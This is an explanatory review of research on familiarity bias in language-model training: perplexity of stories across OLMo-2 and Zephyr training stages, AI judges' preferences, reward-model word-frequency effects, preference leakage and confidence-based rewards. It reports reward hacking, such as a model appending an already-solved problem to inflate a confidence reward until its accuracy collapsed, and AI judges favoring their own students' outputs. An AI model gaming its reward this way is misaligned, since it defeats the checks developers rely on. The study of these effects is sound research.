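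The researchers measured each story's surprise score, its average surprise per token under a reader model. At first, they gave the reader model the story without its prompt, which made the first few tokens very hard to predict. These tokens have little effect on a long story's average but dominate a short story's. One story consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 per token, equivalent to a perplexity of almost 500. Scored this way, short stories would seem original just because they were short. The researchers fixed this by placing the prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens only.

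They then measured predictability in two ways. For an outside view, they computed the story's surprise score under the other family's base model. For a family view, they took the surprise score under the family's final model and subtracted the score under its base model. A negative result means training made the story more predictable under that family's model.

| Writer | Outside view | Family view |
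|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

Both families' stories became more predictable to an outside reader. The average surprise of Zephyr's stories fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after fine-tuning, a drop in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9. The perplexity of OLMo-2's stories fell from 6.8 to 5.7.

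From the outside view, nearly all of this change happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which nobody compares answers. DPO then made the stories slightly less predictable. A preference for familiar text among raters therefore can't directly explain the drop in these two families, though it could have influenced which example answers the developers used for fine-tuning.

In the family view, DPO made the stories more familiar again. The order from base to fine-tuned to DPO was the same for all ten prompts in both families. Part of this pattern comes from the setup, because the base and final models each scored some of their own stories, and models predict their own text easily. But the same change appears in OLMo-2's fine-tuned and DPO stories, which neither scoring model wrote.

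Some of the familiarity comes from a general chatbot style. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the other family's base and final models, the results for individual stories correlated with the first ones at .68 and .80. After they subtracted this shared part, about two-thirds of the change across stages remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr. Training seems to give each family its own habits as well as a style that other assistants can predict.

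### Whether the judges changed too

Next, the same seven models each judged stories written by the other model family. Because base models often can't follow instructions, the researchers showed them two stories labeled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token instead of asking for a written verdict. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. A coding error made the sentence begin "The more better response", but in a later check, two of the judges did about as well or better with correct grammar.

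Each judge compared 200 pairs. For stories $x$ and $y$, the researchers fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks $x$. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story at equal length. If training created a taste for predictable writing, $b$ should become more negative from one stage to the next.

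For OLMo-2, $b$ was −.057 in the base model and −.048, −.064 and −.069 in the later stages. The average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise score, so the base judge picked the more predictable story about 2.3 percentage points more often than an indifferent judge would. For the final judge, this difference was only about half a percentage point larger. Zephyr's $b$ was +.024 in the base model, +.023 after fine-tuning and +.076 after DPO, so the final judge slightly favored the less predictable story.

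The estimates are too uncertain to show that nothing changed. Stories written for the same prompt have much in common, so the study has only ten independent units, one for each prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated how large a shift toward predictable stories could have gone undetected. For an average pair, the largest upper bound was 2.7 points. For a pair with a larger difference in predictability than 90% of the others, the bounds were 4.9 points for stories read by OLMo-2's judges and 4.3 for those read by Zephyr's. They decided on this calculation after seeing the main results and warn that intervals based on ten prompts may be too narrow.

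A shift of this size could still matter. The 3.6-point advantage calculated earlier from Awuni and colleagues' estimate was enough to change places on a leaderboard. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that training could have added a bias large enough to matter in practice without this study detecting it.

The study also looks at how a preference changes, not at the preference itself. OLMo-2's base model was the only judge with a statistically significant preference for predictable stories. That would fit the idea that judges acquire this preference in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, before anyone trains them as assistants. But Zephyr's base model did not have it, so pretraining alone doesn't seem to guarantee it.

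Every pair contained stories from two different training stages, and the later-stage stories were usually more predictable. A judge that likes the polish of a fully trained model's stories would therefore seem to like predictability. When the researchers adjusted for the training stage of the model that wrote each story, OLMo-2's slopes moved toward zero or became positive, so they do not claim that the judges prefer either predictable or unpredictable stories.

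### When "more creative" stops working

A judge's preferences mean little if it can't tell a story from nonsense, so the researchers paired each of 60 stories with a copy whose words were in random order. They decided beforehand that a judge should prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. They asked once which response was better and once which was more creative.

| Judge | Picked the intact story as better | Picked the intact story as more creative |
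|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked about quality, but only the two base models passed when asked about creativity. Among the trained models, OLMo-2's judges mostly chose whichever story was labeled A, while Zephyr's fine-tuned judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Putting the prompt in each model's chat format did not help, but replacing the word "creative" with "better" did.

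Nik Khah and Bahreini think Zephyr's fine-tuned judge treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Scrambled text is unusual, but creativity normally also requires some value. This error is the opposite of a familiarity bias. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could reward nonsense.

On pairs of real stories, the trained judges' answers about creativity were less erratic. For example, Zephyr's fine-tuned judge preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. After training, OLMo-2's judges leaned less toward predictable stories when asked about creativity, and Zephyr's leaned more toward unpredictable ones. Neither result suggests that training made the judges favor predictable writing more.

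Other habits did become stronger. When asked for the more creative story, trained judges in both families favored longer stories more than their base models did, and the final versions' choices depended more on the order of the stories. When asked for the better story, Zephyr's judges again favored longer ones, but OLMo-2's favored shorter ones. The length results are hard to interpret because the researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens. The longest stories were therefore the most likely to lack an ending, which a judge might reasonably mark down.

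The judges were also poor at noticing whether a story answered its prompt. Given one story written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt, they preferred the matching story only 50% to 70% of the time. A more predictable story may be a better response to its prompt, but that would have had little effect on these judges' choices.

### Trying to vary predictability alone

To separate a preference for predictability from a preference for a later model's style, Nik Khah and Bahreini needed pairs of equally good stories, written by the same model, that differed only in how predictable they were. They tried to make such pairs with Zephyr's final model and twelve prompts, this time letting the stories finish. They set two conditions before showing any pair to a judge. One story in each pair had to be less predictable to an outside reader model, and the less predictable stories had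 to be coherent. The two researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which stories were less predictable, and required every less predictable story to score at least 3, with a median of at least 4.

The researchers first told the model to write a response to which it would assign a probability below 10%. The resulting stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones overall, and were the less predictable of the two in only 11 of 29 pairs. The model wrote melodramas about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be typical of strange stories and therefore predictable to a reader model.

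Next, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, by an average of 0.77 per token. But the four higher-temperature stories they read had a median coherence of 3.5, and one scored 2. In that story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, disappeared centuries ago. The ordinary stories in the same four pairs all scored 5.

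Finally, they looked for pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Using the same tokens to choose the pairs and measure the difference would exaggerate it, because some gaps would be wide by luck. So they chose the pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the difference on the other half, where it was 0.18 per token. They then read the pair with the widest gap for each of four prompts. Two of the four less predictable stories were broken and scored 1 and 2, but the other two scored 4 and 4.5.

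The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below, compared with one of the more predictable ones. No method met both conditions, so they never ran the experiment on AI judges.

The sample is small, and both raters knew the purpose of the study. Still, the results support the concern that, in the HelpSteer regressions, a model's unlikely words may have led to worse responses. A judge is right to reject an unpredictable story that contradicts itself, but a researcher who looked only at the perplexities would count that rejection as evidence of familiarity bias.

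High surprise was also an unreliable sign of a broken story. The researchers marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, and only one was in the most surprising quarter of its story. Some of the most surprising sentences contained odd premises, such as a bill for a thousand "cosmic surgeries". Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that penalizing surprising text could remove inventive ideas and leave the contradictions.

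### Stories by people and stories by models

Studies that include human writing seem to conflict with Nik Khah and Bahreini's result. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a dataset from an online forum, and 100 stories by five language models. The researchers measured the stories' perplexity and other textual features, then had people and an AI judge rate them on the same 11 dimensions of creativity. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, the AI judge preferred the style typical of AI writing to the unpredictability of the human stories.

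Both findings can be correct. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how training changed a judge, but a judge could already prefer predictable writing before post-training and keep that preference. Their judges also compared only stories written by models. A judge might like the tone and structure of AI writing in general but have no preference between two AI stories that differ in predictability. It would then favor AI stories over human ones and still have a slope near zero in their regression. Models also favored AI-written product descriptions in experiments by Laurito and colleagues, and perplexity was only one possible reason.

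AI and human stories differ in many ways besides predictability. An AI story may have cleaner grammar or a more complete plot than a story from an online forum, and a judge could reasonably reward those qualities. If a judge rates AI stories higher than human raters do, it is probably responding to something other than what people value, but that might not be predictability.

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with professional writers to adapt a standard psychological test of creativity to short stories. Experienced writers' stories did considerably better on it than the models' stories, and the models' assessments of creativity differed from the experts'. That disagreement could come from a taste for familiar prose, but also from a poor grasp of plot or from confusion about the word "creative" like that of Zephyr's judges. The models are several generations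 old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones write or judge.

The size of the judges may also matter. Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in larger models, and a preference for predictable stories could also grow with size. The 7-billion-parameter judges in the stage-by-stage study often failed to notice that a story answered the wrong prompt, so they may have been too weak to show any consistent literary taste. It is equally possible that stronger judges have less of this bias because they recognize good unpredictable writing more often. The study tested two model families at one size, so we can't tell from it which possibility is right. Its ten prompts for very short stories also leave out most kinds of creative writing.

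A test on human stories alone would avoid several of these problems. Researchers could take the 100 stories from WritingPrompts, subtract people's ratings from an AI judge's, and check whether the difference correlates with perplexity. Because people wrote all the stories, differences between human and AI style couldn't produce the result, and the human ratings would provide a standard of quality. With 100 stories, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .28 in either direction. It could detect a bias as strong as most of those Ohi and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5, but would probably miss one as weak as those they measured in Llama-2-13B.

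## How the preference enters the reward

A familiarity bias can change what a model writes only if it changes the reward, the number that training maximizes. The reward may come from a reward model fitted to preference labels, from an AI judge, or, in some recent methods, from the confidence of the model being trained. The source determines whose probabilities are used to define familiar text.

### Word frequency in reward models

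A reward model can score any text, so researchers can test it on answers that no person would write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

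They then looked up how common the words are in written and spoken English and used the logarithm of that frequency to predict the score. In a second regression, they added each word's sentiment, which is how positive or negative experts had judged it to be:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log(\text{frequency}) + c \times \text{sentiment}$$

A positive $b$ means the reward model tends to score a common word above a rare word with the same sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive and statistically significant $b$.

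| Question | Without the sentiment term | With the sentiment term |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Zajonc found that common words tend to be pleasant, and pleasant words are good answers to a question about the best thing ever, so much of the frequency effect for that question comes from sentiment. For the worst thing ever, the good answers are unpleasant words, so the pleasantness of common words lowers their scores and hides part of the frequency effect. As expected, adjusting for sentiment weakened the effect for the positive questions and strengthened it for the negative one. The negative question gives the best evidence of a frequency bias, since pleasantness can't explain why common words score well there.

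The counts measure how consistent the effect is, but not how large. Some of the drop from 10 to 2 could also come from a loss of statistical power, if the second regression excluded words without a sentiment rating. Sentiment is only one aspect of a good answer. For example, "war" is more common than "shipwreck" and arguably a better answer to the negative question, because common words often name broader things.

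Word frequency also differs from predictability as a reader model measures it. "The" is the most common English word but a useless answer to these questions. Yet it ranked near the top when Christian and colleagues listed the tokens that several Gemma chat models gave the highest probability of coming first. Their regression is therefore closer to Zajonc's work on exposure than to the HelpSteer regressions, and they call their result a "mere-exposure effect". The effect is an average tendency with striking exceptions. One Gemma-based model placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012, among its ten highest-scoring answers to the "greatest" question.

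One-word answers are useful here because they don't differ in layout, grammar or organization, any of which could explain the results for human preference data. But reward models learn from comparisons of whole responses, so a single word is an unusual input for them. A reward model also scores the response as a whole rather than adding up scores for separate words. A preference for common words could therefore be large in a one-word answer and negligible in a 300-word one, where content and length vary much more.

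Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with very high scores. They started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the reward. For the smallest of the ten models, the best single token scored 4.6 on the "greatest" question, while a three-token string (two asterisks, "LIFE" and a period) scored 9.4. One of the best long answers to a similar question ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A base model would presumably give that sentence a very low probability, so the text that maximizes this reward model's score is not the most predictable text. However, such searches tend to find strange inputs for any neural network, and they are weak evidence of how the model ranks two ordinary answers.

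### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Christian and colleagues suspect that a reward model inherits the frequency bias from the language model it was built on. If so, a reward model could favor familiar words even if the annotators had no such preference.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tested inheritance more directly, though for values instead of word frequency. It used two lists of words from psychology, one about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and one about relationships ("love", "friends"). Across 54 variations of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was negative. The differences were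 medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In one earlier comparison, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to forms of "Love" and "Freedom".

The researchers found the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. They ranked 82 nouns from the lists by the log-probability that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to each noun as an answer. For positive questions, Llama ranked achievement words higher and Gemma ranked relationship words higher, in both the chat and base versions. So a reward model tends to reward the kinds of words that its base model makes likely. This supports the idea of inheritance, but the study only compares groups of words between model families. It does not estimate a typicality weight, which is how much the reward rises with the log-probability of a response.

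To see how long the influence lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest early in training, then narrowed until about a third of the way through, when it leveled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference, but a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

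More labels should therefore weaken the preferences a reward model inherits from its base model, while making it fit the annotators' shared preferences more closely. If the frequency slope shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows, the frequency bias probably came from the base model. If the slope stays the same or grows, the labels are the more likely source. Other researchers could run this test because the 2026 study's trained reward models are public.

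The distinction also matters for the HelpSteer estimates of the typicality weight, which describe the annotators' ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings could have a larger weight if it adds a preference from its own base model, or a smaller one if it fails to pick up the annotators' preference.

### How small regularities grow

A reward model can also respond to a feature much more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features common in chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each one, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. In the jargon version, for example, a sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had the result rewritten without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Because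 both versions were rewrites, the comparison was less likely to pick up general effects of rewriting.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For 100 pairs per feature, three people also chose the answer they preferred. The models picked the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Random choices would conflict in about half. The reward models exceeded that rate on jargon and vagueness, but on lists they conflicted with people in only about 15% of pairs, since people liked lists too.

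Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for these features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the rate was 54.4%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

Even a gap of 0.18 can produce a very one-sided preference. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly this gap and scores pairs of answers that differ only in jargon. It gives the jargon version a 54.4% chance of winning, which matches the labels, but it always scores that version higher. A researcher who counts which answer scores higher would find a 100% preference for jargon. Likewise, if annotators chose the more predictable of two equally good responses 57% of the time, the gap would be only 0.28, but the predictable response would always score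 higher.

Part of the growth that Bharadwaj and colleagues report could arise this way. They correlated each feature with people's choices and a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs, and the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. But they recorded only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much, so the larger correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model exaggerated the size of the preference.

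The difference in sign needs another explanation. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than the training labels would suggest. In ordinary responses, technical terms may often accompany expertise. A reward model trained only on such responses can't easily separate the effects of the two on people's preferences, so it may reward the terms even when the expertise is missing. A reward model could learn to prefer predictable text in the same way, from labels that favored clear writing.

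The study did not measure perplexity, and some of its five features probably make text easier to predict while others make it harder. Lists and vague, general claims are probably easy to predict. Jargon uses rare words, so it probably makes an answer harder to predict, yet the reward models favored it, which a general preference for familiar text can't explain.

### AI judges as labelers and graders

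When an AI judge labels the training pairs, its labels replace the annotators' choices. Text then counts as familiar if the judge itself assigns it high probability. Awuni and colleagues compared judges from different model families and found that the same answer can be much more familiar to one judge than to another.

If the judge and the trained model belong to the same family, text the trained model was already likely to write also tends to be predictable to the judge, so a familiarity bias strengthens the model's existing tendencies. If they belong to different families, the bias pulls the trained model toward the judge's tendencies.

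Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller base model on each set of answers. The larger models were the "teachers" and the fine-tuned copies were their "students". The students then competed on two chatbot benchmarks, with the teachers as judges.

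Their score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate across the two teachers. With $W_{AA}$ as the win rate that teacher A gives its own student and $\bar{W}_A$ as that student's average from both teachers, it is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, both averages are 50% and the leakage score is 20%. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% when the students were copies of Mistral-7B and 27.9% when they were copies of Qwen-2.5-14B. The Llama and Gemini pair also scored high, at 16.4% and 21.9% respectively, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1% and 1.7%. Perhaps neither GPT-4o nor Llama favored its own student, but because the score depends on disagreement between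 the judges, it would also be near zero if both favored the same style.

Li and colleagues then used judges that were less closely related to the teachers, with GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
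| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and the judge still favored that student. The last row is closer to what a developer gets by choosing an older judge from the same company, and the effect nearly disappears there.

In all of these experiments, the students imitated a teacher's answers. The effect was much smaller, with a leakage score of 5.2%, when the judge's taste entered only through preference labels. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the students on answers written by people, had each teacher pick the better of two responses to each prompt, and trained the students on those choices with DPO. The teachers presumably agreed about most pairs, so the students' training data differed far less than when each student copied a different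 teacher. One comparison with one pair of students is too little evidence to conclude that preference labels generally transmit less of a judge's taste than imitation does.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students' answers. When asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small text classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore had distinctive features, which may have influenced the judges even though they didn't recognize whose answers they were. Pombal and colleagues found a different pattern in judges that grade their own answers, where self-preference was stronger for answers the judge recognized.

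To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, changing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference. But any rewriting adds some of the rewriter's style to both students' answers, which could lower the score regardless of which feature the researchers meant to change. They also did not measure perplexity, so the judges may have favored a style for reasons other than its predictability.

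Developers can also have an AI judge score new responses directly during reinforcement learning. This removes the separate reward model, along with any preferences it would inherit from its base model, but the judge's bias then affects the reward at every step, including for kinds of responses that no labeled dataset contains. If the judge is a copy of the model in training, the same probabilities produce both the responses and the reward, which is close to rewarding the model for its own confidence.

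### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Some researchers have removed the rater altogether. In a method named Intuitor, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, had a model write seven solutions to each mathematics problem. They rewarded the solutions about which the model was most confident, without checking any answers. Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities at each position with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same chance:

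$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at position $i$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each has a probability of .25 would score 0. Probabilities of .7, .1, .1 and .1 would score 0.43, and probabilities of .97, .01, .01 and .01 would score 2.08.

Self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, regardless of which token the model then picks, so it differs from low perplexity. Other methods reward low entropy. Entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from a distribution, so on average these methods reward a model for text that it can easily predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) uses one formula to express four such rewards as functions of the average confidence per token.

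This is the limiting case of the reward equation from the HelpSteer study, with no quality term and only a term for predictability. Researchers put that term there on purpose, so the results show what can happen when predictability is the entire reward, but not that people or AI judges have a familiarity bias.

The results look surprisingly good at first. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, after ordinary training on correct answers, and after training with Intuitor on the same mathematics problems.

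| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Training a model to be more confident can improve its accuracy if it already tends to be more confident in its correct answers. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 30%, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always solve the first problem but never the second, raising its average accuracy from 45% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving whichever answer was most common among its attempts, and it scored 63.6% on MATH500,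 the same as the model trained on correct answers.

Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. A smaller Qwen model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, mainly because the model learned to stop answering chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. This resembles the rising part of the curve in the likelihood trap experiment, where the least probable text was gibberish.

Rewarding confidence can also fail badly. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed confidence with a fixed copy of the original model instead of the model in training. After about 100 steps, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average confidence per token, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the trained model, but a reward for low entropy also led to collapse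 in their tests.

Later work found that updating the scoring model doesn't always prevent this. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell to zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns that optimizing confidence can detach it from correctness. It distinguishes these methods from ones that use entropy to guide training but still base the reward on checked answers, so that a confident mistake gets no reward.

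Less is known about what happens to the variety of a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tested their models by always taking the most likely next token, which produces one answer per question and can't reveal a loss of variety. The loss could in principle be severe, because, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out, confidence rewards favor distributions that put nearly all the probability on one token. A model that reached this extreme would give the same answer to a prompt every time. That does no harm on a mathematics problem if the answer is correct, but a model repeatedly asked for a joke about coffee would always tell the same one.

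## How training turns a small preference into narrower outputs

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small familiarity bias in preference labels makes a trained model's outputs less varied. They derive this from the objective that preference training maximizes. The algebra is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how the bias is measured, and training can also narrow a model's outputs without this bias.

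### From a biased reward to a sharper distribution

The derivation starts from the formula given earlier for the best possible trained model. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $Z$ for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the prompt left out, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for $r(y)$ and put the result back into the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the resulting identity, which can be written as

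$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every trained model $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Zhang and colleagues then replace $r$ with their biased reward, $r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$. Raising $e$ to the power $(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in front, and $Z$ absorbs the noise term. The result is

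$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the sharpening exponent $\gamma$ is 1, and equally good responses keep their original relative probabilities. If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is above 1, and the likelier of two equally good responses becomes even more likely relative to the other.

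Suppose a base model produces three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 3, so each probability is cubed and divided by the sum of the cubes.

| Joke | Starting probability | Reward from familiarity | Cube of the probability | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | −.139 | .125 | .78 |
| B | .30 | −.241 | .027 | .17 |
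| C | .20 | −.322 | .008 | .05 |

The effective number of jokes, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy, falls from 2.8 to 1.9. An effective number of 2 means as much variety as two equally common jokes. The rewards for A and C differ by only 0.18, so raters with this bias would pick A over C about 55% of the time. Yet training raises the ratio of A to C in the model's outputs from 2.5 to almost 16.

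The KL coefficient, $\beta$, affects the result as much as the bias does. With the same raters and a $\beta$ of 0.05, $\gamma$ is 5, A gets 92% of the probability, and the effective number of jokes is 1.4. With a $\beta$ of 1, A gets 53% and the effective number is 2.7.

Higher quality can counteract the sharpening. The trained model in the table would tell C as often as A only if C's true reward were 0.27 higher. Raters without a familiarity bias would see that difference as a slight advantage and pick C about 57% of the time.

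### The size of the effect with the HelpSteer estimate

An $\alpha$ of 0.2 is much larger than the HelpSteer data suggest for a short joke. The HelpSteer estimate of about 0.57 is on the per-token scale, as noted earlier. With $\alpha$ on that scale, the exponent for responses of $n$ tokens is

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 200 tokens, $\gamma$ is about 1.03. These conversions are calculated from the published estimate and an assumed $\beta$, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them. If the three jokes were each 20 tokens long, $\gamma$ would be about 1.29. The trained model would tell them 55%, 28% and 17% of the time, and the effective number of jokes would fall only from 2.8 to 2.7.

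An exponent of 1.03 can have a large effect because it applies to very small probabilities. For 200-token responses, one standard deviation of the difference in log-probability between equally correct HelpSteer responses is about 124. Multiplying 124 by the extra exponent of 0.0285 gives about 3.5, so training would multiply the odds of the more typical response by about $e^{3.5}$, or 33. Raising the odds ratio of 1.42 to the power $1/\beta = 10$ gives the same factor.

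This hardly matters for two particular texts, because the base model already gives the more typical one $e^{124}$ times the probability of the other and would almost never write the unusual one anyway. But there are far more possible unusual texts than typical ones, so a base model might write an unusual answer half the time even though each one is extremely improbable. If conventional and unusual answers differ by one standard deviation, the factor of 33 changes the odds of a conventional answer from even to 33 to 1, and the trained model writes one 97% of the time.

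A bias of the size estimated from HelpSteer could thus push a model strongly toward conventional kinds of answers without making it repeat a single text. It explains less well why a model would tell the same coffee joke five times. For a 20-token joke to have a $\gamma$ of 3, either $\beta$ would have to be about 0.014 or raters would have to favor familiar jokes about seven times as strongly as the HelpSteer estimate implies.

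The factor of 33 is uncertain. It falls to about 6 if $\beta$ is 0.2 or if half of the estimated $\alpha$ reflects better writing instead of bias, and it rises to about 1,100 if $\beta$ is 0.05. The calculation also assumes that the reward is on the Bradley-Terry scale, but developers sometimes rescale rewards before training, which changes the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. A model's own answers to one prompt may also vary less in predictability than the HelpSteer pairs do.

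### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the optimum, but real training stops earlier, and a network can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the ideal distribution is out of reach and the reward only records whether an answer is valid. Suppose the network can learn either of two behaviors. One gives valid answers 90% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model. The other is narrower, with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 3. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the broader behavior scores higher on the objective, 0.85 to 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the narrower one scores higher, 0.96 to 0.895. A small penalty can therefore lead to mode collapse even though the ideal distribution contains every valid answer in its original proportion.

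The derivation also assumes that the competing responses have the same true reward. Zhang and colleagues say approximate equality is enough, but dividing by $\beta$ magnifies small differences in quality as much as small biases. If unbiased raters would prefer one of two answers 57% of the time, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by about 17. Familiarity decides the outcome only if the answers are much closer in quality than in this example, or if quality and familiarity are unrelated across many answers.

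Another assumption is that the starting model is also the reader model, although, as noted earlier, training usually starts from a fine-tuned model. The optimum for equally good responses is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

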